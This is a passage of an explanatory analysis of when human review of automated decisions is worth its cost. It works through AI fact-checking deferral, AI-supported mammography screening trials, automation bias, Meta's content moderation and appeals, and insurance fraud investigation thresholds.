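With the best version of Sol, people still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they improve overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. If they decided every statement, they would lower accuracy by 3.4 points. A rule that a person must approve every decision can therefore become more harmful as the software improves, if people keep overruling it as they did in 2024.

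Agarwal and colleagues do not put a price on reviews, but dividing the gain by the deferral rate shows that about 5.1% of reviews prevent an error with GPT-4o, and 2.9% with Sol using web search. A $0.50 review is worth its cost on average only if an error costs at least $10 with GPT-4o, or $17 with Sol. The gain measured in the second stage was 1.6 points, not the predicted 2.3, which would raise the GPT-4o figure to about $14. Fifty cents is a realistic price for this task because people spent about 44 seconds on each deferred statement, which costs 48 cents at the moderator's rate of 65 cents a minute used earlier.

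Suppose an organisation checks one million statements and each error costs $10. With GPT-4o, reviewing the deferred statements costs $227,500 and prevents $230,000 of errors, a net saving of only $2,500. With Sol, the reviews cost $69,500 and prevent only $40,000 of errors.

The organisation could do better by deferring fewer statements. At a score of 0.50, a review raises accuracy by 12 points, so a 50-cent review pays for itself if an error costs at least about $4.20. At scores of 0.33 and 0.69, a review doesn't raise accuracy at all. If an error costs $10, the 5-point minimum calculated earlier narrows the band to roughly 0.40 to 0.60, judging by the published values of V(x). Most of the statements deferred with Sol have scores near the edges of the original band, so few would still be worth reviewing.

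Professional fact-checkers might improve decisions more than these participants, who were members of the public and usually spent less than a minute on a statement. The statements were also politically neutral, and on a contested topic reviewers' opinions could lead them to discount a correct score.

The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 were due to a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key. A sample of 20 is too small to be sure, but if that share is typical, Sol's true error rate is about 5%, not 13.6%, which probably leaves even less for people to correct.

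The predictions for Sol also assume that people would respond to its scores as they did to GPT-4o's. Statements that a much better model can't judge reliably may be harder for people too, in which case deferral would help even less. But people might also learn to trust the better model, and so overrule it less often when it is right.

### Radiologists in the MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested a related arrangement with professionals and real patients in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by an AI system called Transpara, which scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model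 for screen-reading*. A person still read every scan, so the trial tested when a second reader is needed, not whether software can decide alone.

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) report in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* that AI-assisted mammography gives each score to about a tenth of scans. If two radiologists read the highest-scoring tenth and one reads the rest, the average scan needs 1.1 readings instead of 2, a 45% reduction. The measured reduction was 44%.

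Radiologists also found more cancers with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, a statistically significant increase of 29%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. This is a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result ruled out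 an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim, but did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because finding harmless cancers raises measured sensitivity just as finding dangerous ones does. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms) or deaths from breast cancer.

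MASAI also can't separate the effect of the AI choosing which scans get a second reader from the effect of it marking suspicious areas. The marks may explain why one radiologist with AI found more cancers than two without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a person can check its output with little effort, for example by looking again at a marked spot, but no trial has tested this explanation directly.

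### What a second reader is worth

At Linköping University Hospital in Sweden, a radiologist's reading costs about €2.70 per scan and the AI licence about €1.90. The savings on readings cover the licence only if the AI removes at least 70% of second readings. The hospital uses two readers for AI scores of 8 to 10, which removes almost exactly 70%. In Lyth and colleagues' model of 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, the AI saved €20,703 in reading costs and the licence cost €20,840. Under MASAI's rule, which assigns two readers only to scores of 10, total screening costs fell by €5,394.

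Lyth and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the hospital's arrangement would save €59,320 per 1,000 women, because finding cancers earlier would make treatment cheaper. They assume that each extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer, so interval cancers fall by about half in their model. In MASAI they fell by 12%, possibly by chance. If the AI found no more cancers than double reading did, screening would cost slightly more and treatment would cost the same. A shortage of radiologists could still justify the AI, since their time may be worth well more than their hourly pay.

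*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) reached a more radical conclusion for the United Kingdom. It used data from a different Swedish study to compare standard double reading with three ways of using AI. It measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

| Who reads the scan | Change in cost per woman invited | Change in QALYs per woman invited |
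|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −£160 | +0.00009 |
| One person and AI | −£31 | +0.00019 |
| Two people and AI | +£73 | +0.00023 |

Adding one person to the AI costs about £128 per woman and gains 0.0001 QALYs. At the study's value of £20,000 per QALY, that gain is worth £2. The estimate for AI alone is very uncertain and includes a possible loss of 0.00077 QALYs, but even with that loss, the person's contribution would be worth only about £19.

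However, the staff cost of one reading is £25.11 in the model but £4.83 in *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, another analysis of screening in England. At the lower cost, replacing one reader would save less than the £5.91 per scan that Hill and Roadevin allow for the AI and its running costs. The two analyses may count different expenses, but the case for removing a human reader depends heavily on which figure is right.

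False positives can also change which screening arrangement ranks best. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI alone missed the fewest cancers but produced many more false positives, which led to extra tests. Readers assisted by AI had the best economic result. Adding AI without reducing the number of human readings looks expensive in both Britain and the United States. In Hill and Roadevin's model, using two human readers with AI cost about £317,000 per QALY. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* gives about $303,000 per QALY for adding AI to American screening with three-dimensional mammograms.

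### Fatigue and rare cases

Besides the late-morning fall in specificity described earlier, reviewers may show a vigilance decrement. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines this as sensitivity falling or specificity rising the longer someone works. In the terms used here, β rises or α falls, so fatigue need not increase both kinds of error.

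*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 170,000 British cases read by seven people. The readers recalled more women for further tests in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10. The recall rate alone can't show whether they raised fewer false alarms as they settled in or began to miss cancers.

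Fatigue could also make two readers miss the same cancer. In British screening, readers typically go through 30 to 50 women's mammograms without a break, at about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Both readers used to see each batch in the same order, so a lapse in attention near the end would affect the same women's mammograms. The CO-OPS trial randomly assigned some batches to a different order for the second reader and found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected.

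In laboratory experiments, people searching images also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Radiologists in MASAI's standard group found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a reader working at Linköping's rate of 29 scans an hour would find one about every seven hours.

Triage by AI concentrates cancers in one group of scans, which makes them even rarer in the rest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in MASAI, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 18 scans that scored 10, compared with one in 1,100 of the rest. Someone who read only the lower-scoring scans would find one cancer in about 38 hours of reading.

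A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, which would make cancers in the lower-scoring group about half as common. But it gave the top score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, almost the same as the older version's 45.0%. The upgrade therefore gave the top score to more of the cancers that readers already found, but not to more of those they had missed.

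The same effect could occur in any audit sample. Reviewers who know that nearly all automated decisions are correct may check them less carefully and underestimate the software's error rate.

### Habitual approval

The fact-checkers trusted the AI too little, but reviewers can also approve whatever the software suggests. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

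| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists corrected some of the software's wrong suggestions, but they also rejected some right ones. If they kept doing both at the same rates, they would be more accurate than the software only if it was wrong in more than 28% of cases. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure is about 51%. Such reviewers could therefore improve decisions on the doubtful cases that a system defers, but make decisions worse overall if they had to approve every case.

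The experiment probably overstates the problem in ordinary practice, because its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real screening software and the ratings did not affect any patient. The experiment does show that experience reduces the tendency to follow bad advice but does not eliminate it.

A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez reports that 10 British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI while researchers tracked their eye movements. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. When a system marks parts of a deferred case, the reviewer may pay less attention to the rest. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

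People habitually approve the decisions of other people as well as those of machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's verdict may therefore add less than one who works independently.

People who rely on software may also get worse at working without it. In four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so differences between patients or seasons could explain some or all of the fall. If the effect is real, a company's estimates of its reviewers' error rates from before it introduced software could be too low afterwards.

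### Remedies

Training has not prevented people from following bad advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training reduced the problem.

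Explaining the software's reasoning may not help people improve its decisions. Sánchez argues that explanations produced after a prediction can make people trust the prediction more without making them better at spotting mistakes. The evidence for this is limited, and explanations that show how a model actually works could be more useful.

If people give the AI too little weight, exaggerating its scores could compensate, for example by displaying 100% when the true score is 80%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7%, nearly matching selective automation, if people kept responding as before. Once people learned to correct for the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated scores. The researchers did not test exaggeration on participants.

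In the fact-checking experiment, limiting the scores to three possible values worked as well as using the full range, but it did not make people more accurate.

Hiding the software's opinion until reviewers have recorded their own might also reduce habitual approval. The fact-checking experiment did not test this approach, but hiding the scores on deferred statements reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggests that reviewers would lose little accuracy. Accuracy could fall more in mammography, where the software's marks may point to cancers that a radiologist would otherwise miss. A company could measure the effect by hiding the software's output on a random share of deferred cases and comparing reviewers' error rates with and without it.

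## What does deferral achieve in content moderation?

Social media platforms send only a tiny share of posts to human reviewers. In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, according to Lykouris and Weng, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's 15,000 reviewers handled just over 2 million items a day in late 2021, or about 133 each. At the 2023 volume, that would be roughly one post in a thousand, and reviewing every post at the same pace would take about 15 million people.

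### Thresholds in practice

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two common arrangements. If users have reported a post, the software removes it when its score is above an upper threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. If the post is new and nobody has reported it, the software leaves it up when its score is below a lower threshold, meaning it is very likely to be harmless, and otherwise sends it to a person. Reported posts have no lower threshold, which makes sense if a report is good evidence of a violation, because few reported posts would then score low enough to be left up without review. Each content rule has its own threshold, so a platform can treat nudity differently from threats.

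Thresholds save money only if the score identifies the decisions that are likely to be wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* tested this with a second model that predicted a language model's mistakes from several signals, including the probabilities behind the language model's answer, its stated confidence and whether it had flagged the evidence or the rule as unclear. In one test, GPT-4o-mini got 150 of about 900 decisions on texts wrong. The reported cost fell from $127 without review to $38 when people reviewed the 148 decisions that the second model rated most likely to be wrong. Using the best single measure of confidence instead sent 331 decisions to people, and the reported cost was $132, more than with no review.

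These figures overstate the benefit because the published formula subtracts the cost of each caught error twice. At $127 for 150 errors, each error costs about 85 cents. A review costs 0.64 times as much, or 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone cost about $80. Counting each caught error once gives a total of roughly $120, hardly less than without review. For the single measure, the total is more than $200. The second model still chose cases much better, finding nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But at this review cost, at least 64% of the reviewed decisions have to be wrong for review to save money, and only about two-thirds were.

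### Forecasting the queue

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to predict how long posts would wait for review. It replays past review jobs, reviewers' shifts and skills, and the growth in each post's views. Managers can change the staffing or the thresholds and see what would have happened.

In one example, a plan to move a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas would have raised their workload by 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, when they had 1,660 hours available. The average time to a decision would have risen from about three minutes to 22, because a team with almost no idle time can't catch up after a busy spell. A platform that widens its deferral band to use up reviewers' last spare minutes could therefore delay every other review.

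Facebook also used the simulator to choose thresholds. In a case study, a program checked posts at intervals and sent some to reviewers based on their type, classifier score and number of views. A post with few views on Monday could go to a reviewer on Tuesday if it had spread. Sending more posts to reviewers left fewer severe violations misclassified. Makhijani and colleagues used simulated data for their graphs and hid the scales to protect company information, so outsiders can't work out how many reviews it took to prevent one mistake.

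### Views, severity and speed

A review prevents harm only to people who have not yet seen the post. Avadhanula and colleagues measure the benefit of removing a violating post by its integrity value:

(predicted future views + constant) × severity.

The constant stops the system from neglecting severe posts with small audiences. Suppose the constant is 1,000, a terrorist video with a severity of 50 will get 200 more views, and a nude photograph with a severity of 1 will get 20,000. The video's integrity value is 60,000 and the photograph's is 21,000. Without the constant, the photograph would rank first, with a value of 20,000 to the video's 10,000.

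Timing matters most for posts that spread quickly. Suppose that a clip of a fight will get 10,000 more views, half of the remaining views coming every three hours, and that a video promoting extreme diets will get 4,000, with half of the remaining views coming every two days. Each has a 50% chance of breaking the rules and stays up until a reviewer, who never errs, reaches it. If each view of a violating post does 0.1 cents of harm, the gain from review is:

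| Wait before review | Fight clip | Diet video |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 hours | $2.50 | $1.92 |
| 12 hours | $0.31 | $1.68 |
| 24 hours | $0.02 | $1.41 |

If a review costs 50 cents, not counting the harm done by delay, the clip remains worth reviewing for about ten hours and the diet video for four days.

The best order also depends on whether the team will have time for both. After six hours, reviewing the clip would gain $1.25 and reviewing the diet video $1.83, so a team with time for only one should choose the diet video. A team that will reach both should start with the clip, because the value of reviewing it falls by about 29 cents an hour, compared with less than 3 cents for the diet video. Meta's system takes the second approach. It ranks posts by how fast their integrity value is changing, using an adaptation of a scheduling method called the cμ rule. Makhijani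 and colleagues point out that the theory behind this rule assumes steady arrivals and enough staff, neither of which Facebook had.

### Adjusting the scores as violations change

Meta at first gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers' time, but these shares could not keep up with changing trends. It then ranked all posts with a single general model, which was less precise on some violations than models built for them. The system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe combines the specialised models. It rescales their scores to make them comparable and uses the highest as its estimate of a post's severity. If reviewers keep finding that the posts one model flags are harmless, that model's scores count for less. The system updates the scaling every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight.

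This also lets Meta add a new model quickly. After a European Championship football final, people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Staff wrote a simple detector for those emojis in posts about football, and the system learned from reviews how far to rely on it. To gather such reviews, the system gives extra priority to posts when a model's reliability is uncertain. Lykouris and Weng's example of texts and videos, described earlier, shows that this kind of optimism can still leave some types of post unreviewed.

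Meta compared the new system with the general model in August 2021, using about 2.1 million reviews. The total integrity value of the posts sent to reviewers was 13% higher under the new system (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed 780,000 more hours of reviewers' time a year to match this. At the earlier moderator's rate of $39 an hour in wages and overheads, those hours would cost about $30 million.

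The size of the benefit is uncertain. The confidence interval is wide, and 780,000 hours is only about 3% of what 15,000 full-time reviewers work in a year. That seems little for a 13% improvement, so the estimate may cover only some of the reviewers. Integrity value is also based on predicted views rather than measured harm. Meta excluded the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets from the results because of world events during the test, so the results can't show how well the system works in a crisis.

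### Meta's shift to AI review

These systems were designed to make good use of a fixed number of reviewers. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In Meta's early tests, the new AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta said it would introduce each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods.

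The Financial Times then reported, as mentioned earlier, that language models had replaced half of requests for human review. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), dates coverage of the change to 25 June. Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

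According to heise online, the newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies this and says it aims to improve quality. Cutting the reviewers counted above would not save that much alone, because 15,000 people working full time at $39 an hour would cost only about $1 billion a year.

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian for an article of 25 November that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that they should leave up, according to Dupré (2026), *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake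 corrected. Meta disputes that its moderation is failing.

The Oversight Board, which independently reviews some of Meta's content decisions, had commented soon after the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw potential for fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

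### What an average error rate leaves out

Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose people used to review 1,000 deferred posts: 800 routine ones and 200 hard ones, such as satire in a less common language. A mistake costs $5 on a routine post and $20 on a hard one, and a review costs 50 cents. The table uses invented error rates and ignores the small cost of running the model.

| Who decides | Mistakes on routine posts | Mistakes on hard posts | All mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
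|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 36 | 100 | $1,040 | $500 | $1,540 |
| Model | 32 | 55 | 87 | $1,260 | $0 | $1,260 |
| Model on routine posts, people on hard ones | 32 | 36 | 68 | $880 | $100 | $980 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but about 50% more on hard posts. Replacing all the reviewers still lowers the total cost, because the platform no longer pays for reviews. Keeping reviewers for the hard posts would lower it much further, provided the software can recognise those posts. Because the 13% figure is an average, judging whether Meta has automated too much would require error rates for people and models on the same posts that used to go to human review, broken down by language and type of violation.

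Meta's published figures offer some support for its position. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta attributes to language models. Its removals also have not become less accurate overall. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. The figures in the later report, described above, were 91% and 92%.

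But these totals would barely change if moderation of hard posts got worse. If posts that people used to review made up 5% of removals, and the share of those removals that were wrong doubled from 10% to 20%, overall accuracy would fall by half a percentage point. A quarterly figure can also hide a short failure. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta calls a very brief period.

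Measuring prevalence with AI could make mistakes still harder to find. Meta has begun using AI tools to help with this and plans to include the results in later reports. If the AI that enforces a rule and the AI that measures compliance both misclassify posts in the same dialect, the measurement will omit violations that enforcement missed. Measured prevalence already depends on how posts are labelled. When Meta changed its reviewers' training and working methods in 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to the change in labelling.

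Replacing reviewers also reduces the supply of new human decisions. Heise online reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If people review only a tenth as many posts of some type, the company may need to pay for extra audit reviews to learn how those posts are changing.

### What people and models cost

*AI vs. Human Moderators* directly compares costs, using 1,500 social media videos in 12 languages. The task was to find videos about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, videos about death, injury or war, and videos made for children, so that advertisers could avoid them. Its authors all work for Zefr, a brand-safety company, as do most of those behind *LLM Performance Predictors*, so they have a commercial interest in moderation that combines people and AI.

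| Who decides | Total cost | Cost per video | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | $974 | 65 cents | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 28 cents | 94% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 4 cents | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 2 cents | 87% | 95% |

The precision and recall figures imply that reviewers made about 41 mistakes and Flash-Lite about 158. The reviewers cost $946 more and made 117 fewer mistakes, so they were worth the extra money only if an average mistake cost more than about $8. An advertisement beside the wrong video may well do less than $8 of damage, while a missed threat of violence on a social network could do far more.

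Using Gemini 2.0 Flash as a first filter would have reduced the cost. It missed 2% of the relevant videos and flagged about 960 videos in total. If people had reviewed just the flagged videos, with the same error rates as before, the total cost would have been about $680, with about 44 mistakes. The saving is modest because more than half of the videos in the sample were relevant. On a platform where nearly everything is acceptable, the same filter could remove a much larger share of the work.

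The reviewers' accuracy may be overstated, because a senior colleague checked only a sample of their decisions and the resulting labels were also used to score the models. All the models are now old, and newer ones could be considerably more accurate. The models also shared some mistakes. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, so checking one model's answer against another's would not have revealed the error.

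### Harm to moderators

The Zefr researchers acknowledge that disturbing material harms reviewers' well-being, but they leave this harm out of their cost comparison. Platforms could estimate its cost as they would for any other occupational risk. Suppose a moderator reviews 133 posts a day for 220 days a year, and the job raises their annual risk of a mental illness by 5 percentage points. If the treatment, lost work and suffering together cost $50,000, the expected harm is $2,500 a year, or about 9 cents per post.

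The harm is unlikely to be spread evenly across posts. If a tenth of the posts are graphic and cause all of it, reviewing one of these costs an extra 85 cents, which raises c from $0.50 to $1.35. With perfect reviewers and the usual error costs of $10 and $4, the deferral band for graphic posts shrinks from 0.05–0.875 to about 0.14–0.66. The platform should therefore let software alone decide more of the graphic posts. If leaving a post up could do severe harm, a higher value of a may still justify the review.

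Meta gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to technology, and the Oversight Board's co-chairs say AI could spare reviewers the worst material. Protecting reviewers is a good reason to automate clear cases, but a weaker reason to automate decisions that the software often gets wrong. If people review those posts, blurring images, showing transcripts first or limiting each reviewer's exposure might reduce the harm.

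### Appeals

European law requires platforms to offer a way to complain. Reviewing removals only when the affected person appeals can also save reviewers a lot of time, because most removals are never appealed. In the earlier programme of one million posts, the software removed 20,000 posts with a score of 0.98, including 400 that were acceptable. Reviewing them all would cost $10,000 and prevent at most $1,600 of losses. If the platform reviews only appeals, and half of the wrongly treated authors appeal but only 1% of the others do, it has 396 appeals to review, for $198, and 200 of them are justified.

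A user's decision to appeal is evidence about whether the post broke the rules. Before the appeal, the post had a 98% chance of breaking them. Among appealed posts, the chance is about 49%, well inside the deferral band of 9.6% to 67.4% for reviewers with 10% error rates. If users who broke the rules appealed as often as those who didn't, the chance would stay at 98%, and reviewing appeals would not be worth its cost. Making appeals easier will help more people who have been wronged, but it could also make an appeal weaker evidence if many rule-breakers start appealing.

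The value of reviewing appeals also depends on speed. If restoring a wrongly removed post immediately recovers the full $4, reviewing the 396 appeals saves about $330 after paying the reviewers and counting the violations they wrongly restore. If the post has lost half its value by the time a reviewer reaches it, reviewing the appeals loses the platform about $30. A platform that puts appeals at the back of the queue could therefore pay for reviews that help almost nobody.

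Appeals rarely reveal violations that the software leaves up. Reports from other users can expose some of these, but not violations in a closed group whose members all approve of them. Appeals also miss wrongful removals when the author gives up or doesn't know how to object. When the platform limits a post's reach instead of removing it, the author may not know. According to The Decoder, one Meta insider says the company's models hide harmless posts in this way as well as removing them.

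A fall in appeals is therefore hard to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the amount of content appealed and later restored fell after changes intended to reduce mistakes. Fewer mistakes would have that effect, but so would fewer removals or a harder appeals process. The number of restored posts is also an imperfect measure of successful appeals, because Meta includes posts it restores after finding a problem itself.

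In the example, even perfect reviewers would uphold 51% of the appeals, although only 2% of the removals were wrong. Dividing the 200 successful appeals by all 20,000 removals gives 1%, half the true error rate. The platform can't correct either figure without knowing how many wronged authors didn't appeal. To estimate that number, it would have to review a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

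## When does it pay to investigate an insurance claim?

An insurer often has to spend money to find out what happened, whereas a moderator can usually judge a post by looking at it. A customer who reports a stolen car knows whether thieves took it, but the insurer doesn't until someone checks. Economists call this problem costly state verification, where the "state" is what happened. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) set out an early model in which the insurer checks every claim and always learns the truth. Customer and insurer then do best to leave small losses uninsured, because checking them would cost more than the protection is worth. This may explain why many policies have a deductible, the part of each loss that customers bear themselves.

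Checking every claim is wasteful. If it deters all cheating, checking slightly fewer claims would too, and the insurer would save the cost of the skipped checks. Townsend showed that random checks can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule about which claims to check.

### Pay or investigate

A platform can remove a doubtful post without review, but an insurer that suspects fraud usually has to choose between paying and investigating. Software can decline a claim that the policy plainly doesn't cover, but refusing an honest customer on suspicion alone could be very expensive. The upper end of the deferral band in the earlier formula approaches 100% as the loss from a wrongful refusal grows. The band for suspected fraud therefore has no upper limit, and the most suspicious claims are the most worth investigating.

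If investigations always reveal the truth, the lower end of the band is c/a, as it was for a perfect reviewer, except that a is now the size of the claim. For a €280 investigation of a €1,284 claim, the lower end is about 22%.

### From fraud indicators to a probability

Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal auditing with scoring*, modeled how an insurer should choose which claims to send to its special investigation unit. When a claim arrives, the insurer notes any fraud indicators, or red flags, such as a customer changing the original claim, pressing for a quick settlement or being reluctant to provide original documents. Honest customers do these things too, so none of them proves fraud.

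The insurer then asks how much more common a given combination of indicators is among fraudulent claims than among honest ones. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem turns it into a probability:

odds of fraud = likelihood ratio × (fraudulent claims ÷ honest claims).

Suppose 8% of all claims are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud before looking at the indicators are 8 to 92. A combination of indicators that is 3.2 times as common among fraudulent claims as among legitimate ones raises the odds to about 0.28, which is a 22% probability of fraud. With the costs above, the insurer should investigate claims whose likelihood ratio is about 3.2 or higher and pay the rest.

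The model's objective is to minimise the total of

cost of all investigations + payments on fraudulent claims that nobody investigates.

Only fraudulent claims count as losses when the insurer pays without investigating, because it owes the money on honest claims anyway. With a lower threshold, the insurer spends more on investigations and loses less to fraud. Dionne and colleagues prove that the best policy is always to set a threshold and investigate every claim above it and none below. This remains true when the investigation unit has a limited budget, but the threshold is then higher because time spent on one claim can't be spent on another.

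A fixed cut-off is compatible with the argument for random checks, because customers can't fully control which indicators the insurer sees. Someone thinking of cheating therefore can't tell whether a particular claim will be investigated.

The cut-off also depends on who is claiming. In the data that Dionne and colleagues used, about 10% of claims were fraudulent in one group of customers with only third-party cover, compared with 5.8% in a reference group. By the formula above, the insurer needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to justify an investigation in the third-party group and about 4.5 in the reference group. However, the published results for the third-party group can't all be right. According to them, the insurer investigates 15.84% of the group's claims and finds fraud in 69.5% of those. That would be about 11% of the group's claims, but only about 10% were fraudulent.

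### Half a million car claims

Dionne and colleagues applied the model to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. They started with 857 claims that staff had referred to the investigation unit, which had established or suspected fraud in 673. For comparison, they randomly selected 1,000 claims that nobody had suspected. A statistical analysis identified 13 useful indicators. The strongest were a warning from an expert, a warning from an outside organisation, and falsified documents or duplicate bills.

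Thirteen indicators, each present or absent, give 8,192 possible combinations. The researchers ranked them by likelihood ratio, treating the indicators as independent among fraudulent claims and among honest ones. The best cut-off was at the 194th combination. The 193 below it account for about 91% of claims, because most claims show few indicators. A claim with no indicators has less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent.

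The table scales the results to the insurer's 500,000 claims. The average claim was €1,284, an investigation cost €280, and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent.

| Policy | Claims investigated | Cost of investigations | Fraudulent claims paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 0 | €0 | €51 million | €51 million |
| Investigate above the cut-off | 9.23% | €13 million | €17 million | €30 million |
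| Investigate any claim with an indicator | 78% | €109 million | €1 million | €110 million |
| Investigate every claim | 100% | €140 million | €0 | €140 million |

The best policy saves €21 million, or 41% of what fraud would otherwise cost. It sends 67% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones to investigators, who find fraud in 57.8% of the claims they examine. Catching the other third of the frauds would take about 454,000 more investigations, which would cost €127 million and prevent €17 million of payments. *Insurance Claims Fraud*, by Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner, uses a different model and similarly finds that an insurer trying to minimise its costs doesn't always gain by eliminating fraud.

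The 57.8% is an average, and claims just above the cut-off have only a 22% chance of being fraudulent. A manager who saw that the unit was wrong about those claims nearly four times out of five might stop referring them, which would raise the unit's success rate but make the insurer lose money.

### What the savings depend on

The estimate that 67% of frauds would reach investigators is probably too high. All the fraudulent claims in the analysis came from files that staff had already found suspicious. Of the 1,000 claims that nobody had suspected, 55 contained some sign of fraud, but the analysis excluded these. If frauds that escape suspicion show fewer indicators, the same cut-off will catch a smaller share. If 40% of frauds reached investigators instead of 67%, the saving would be about €11 million.

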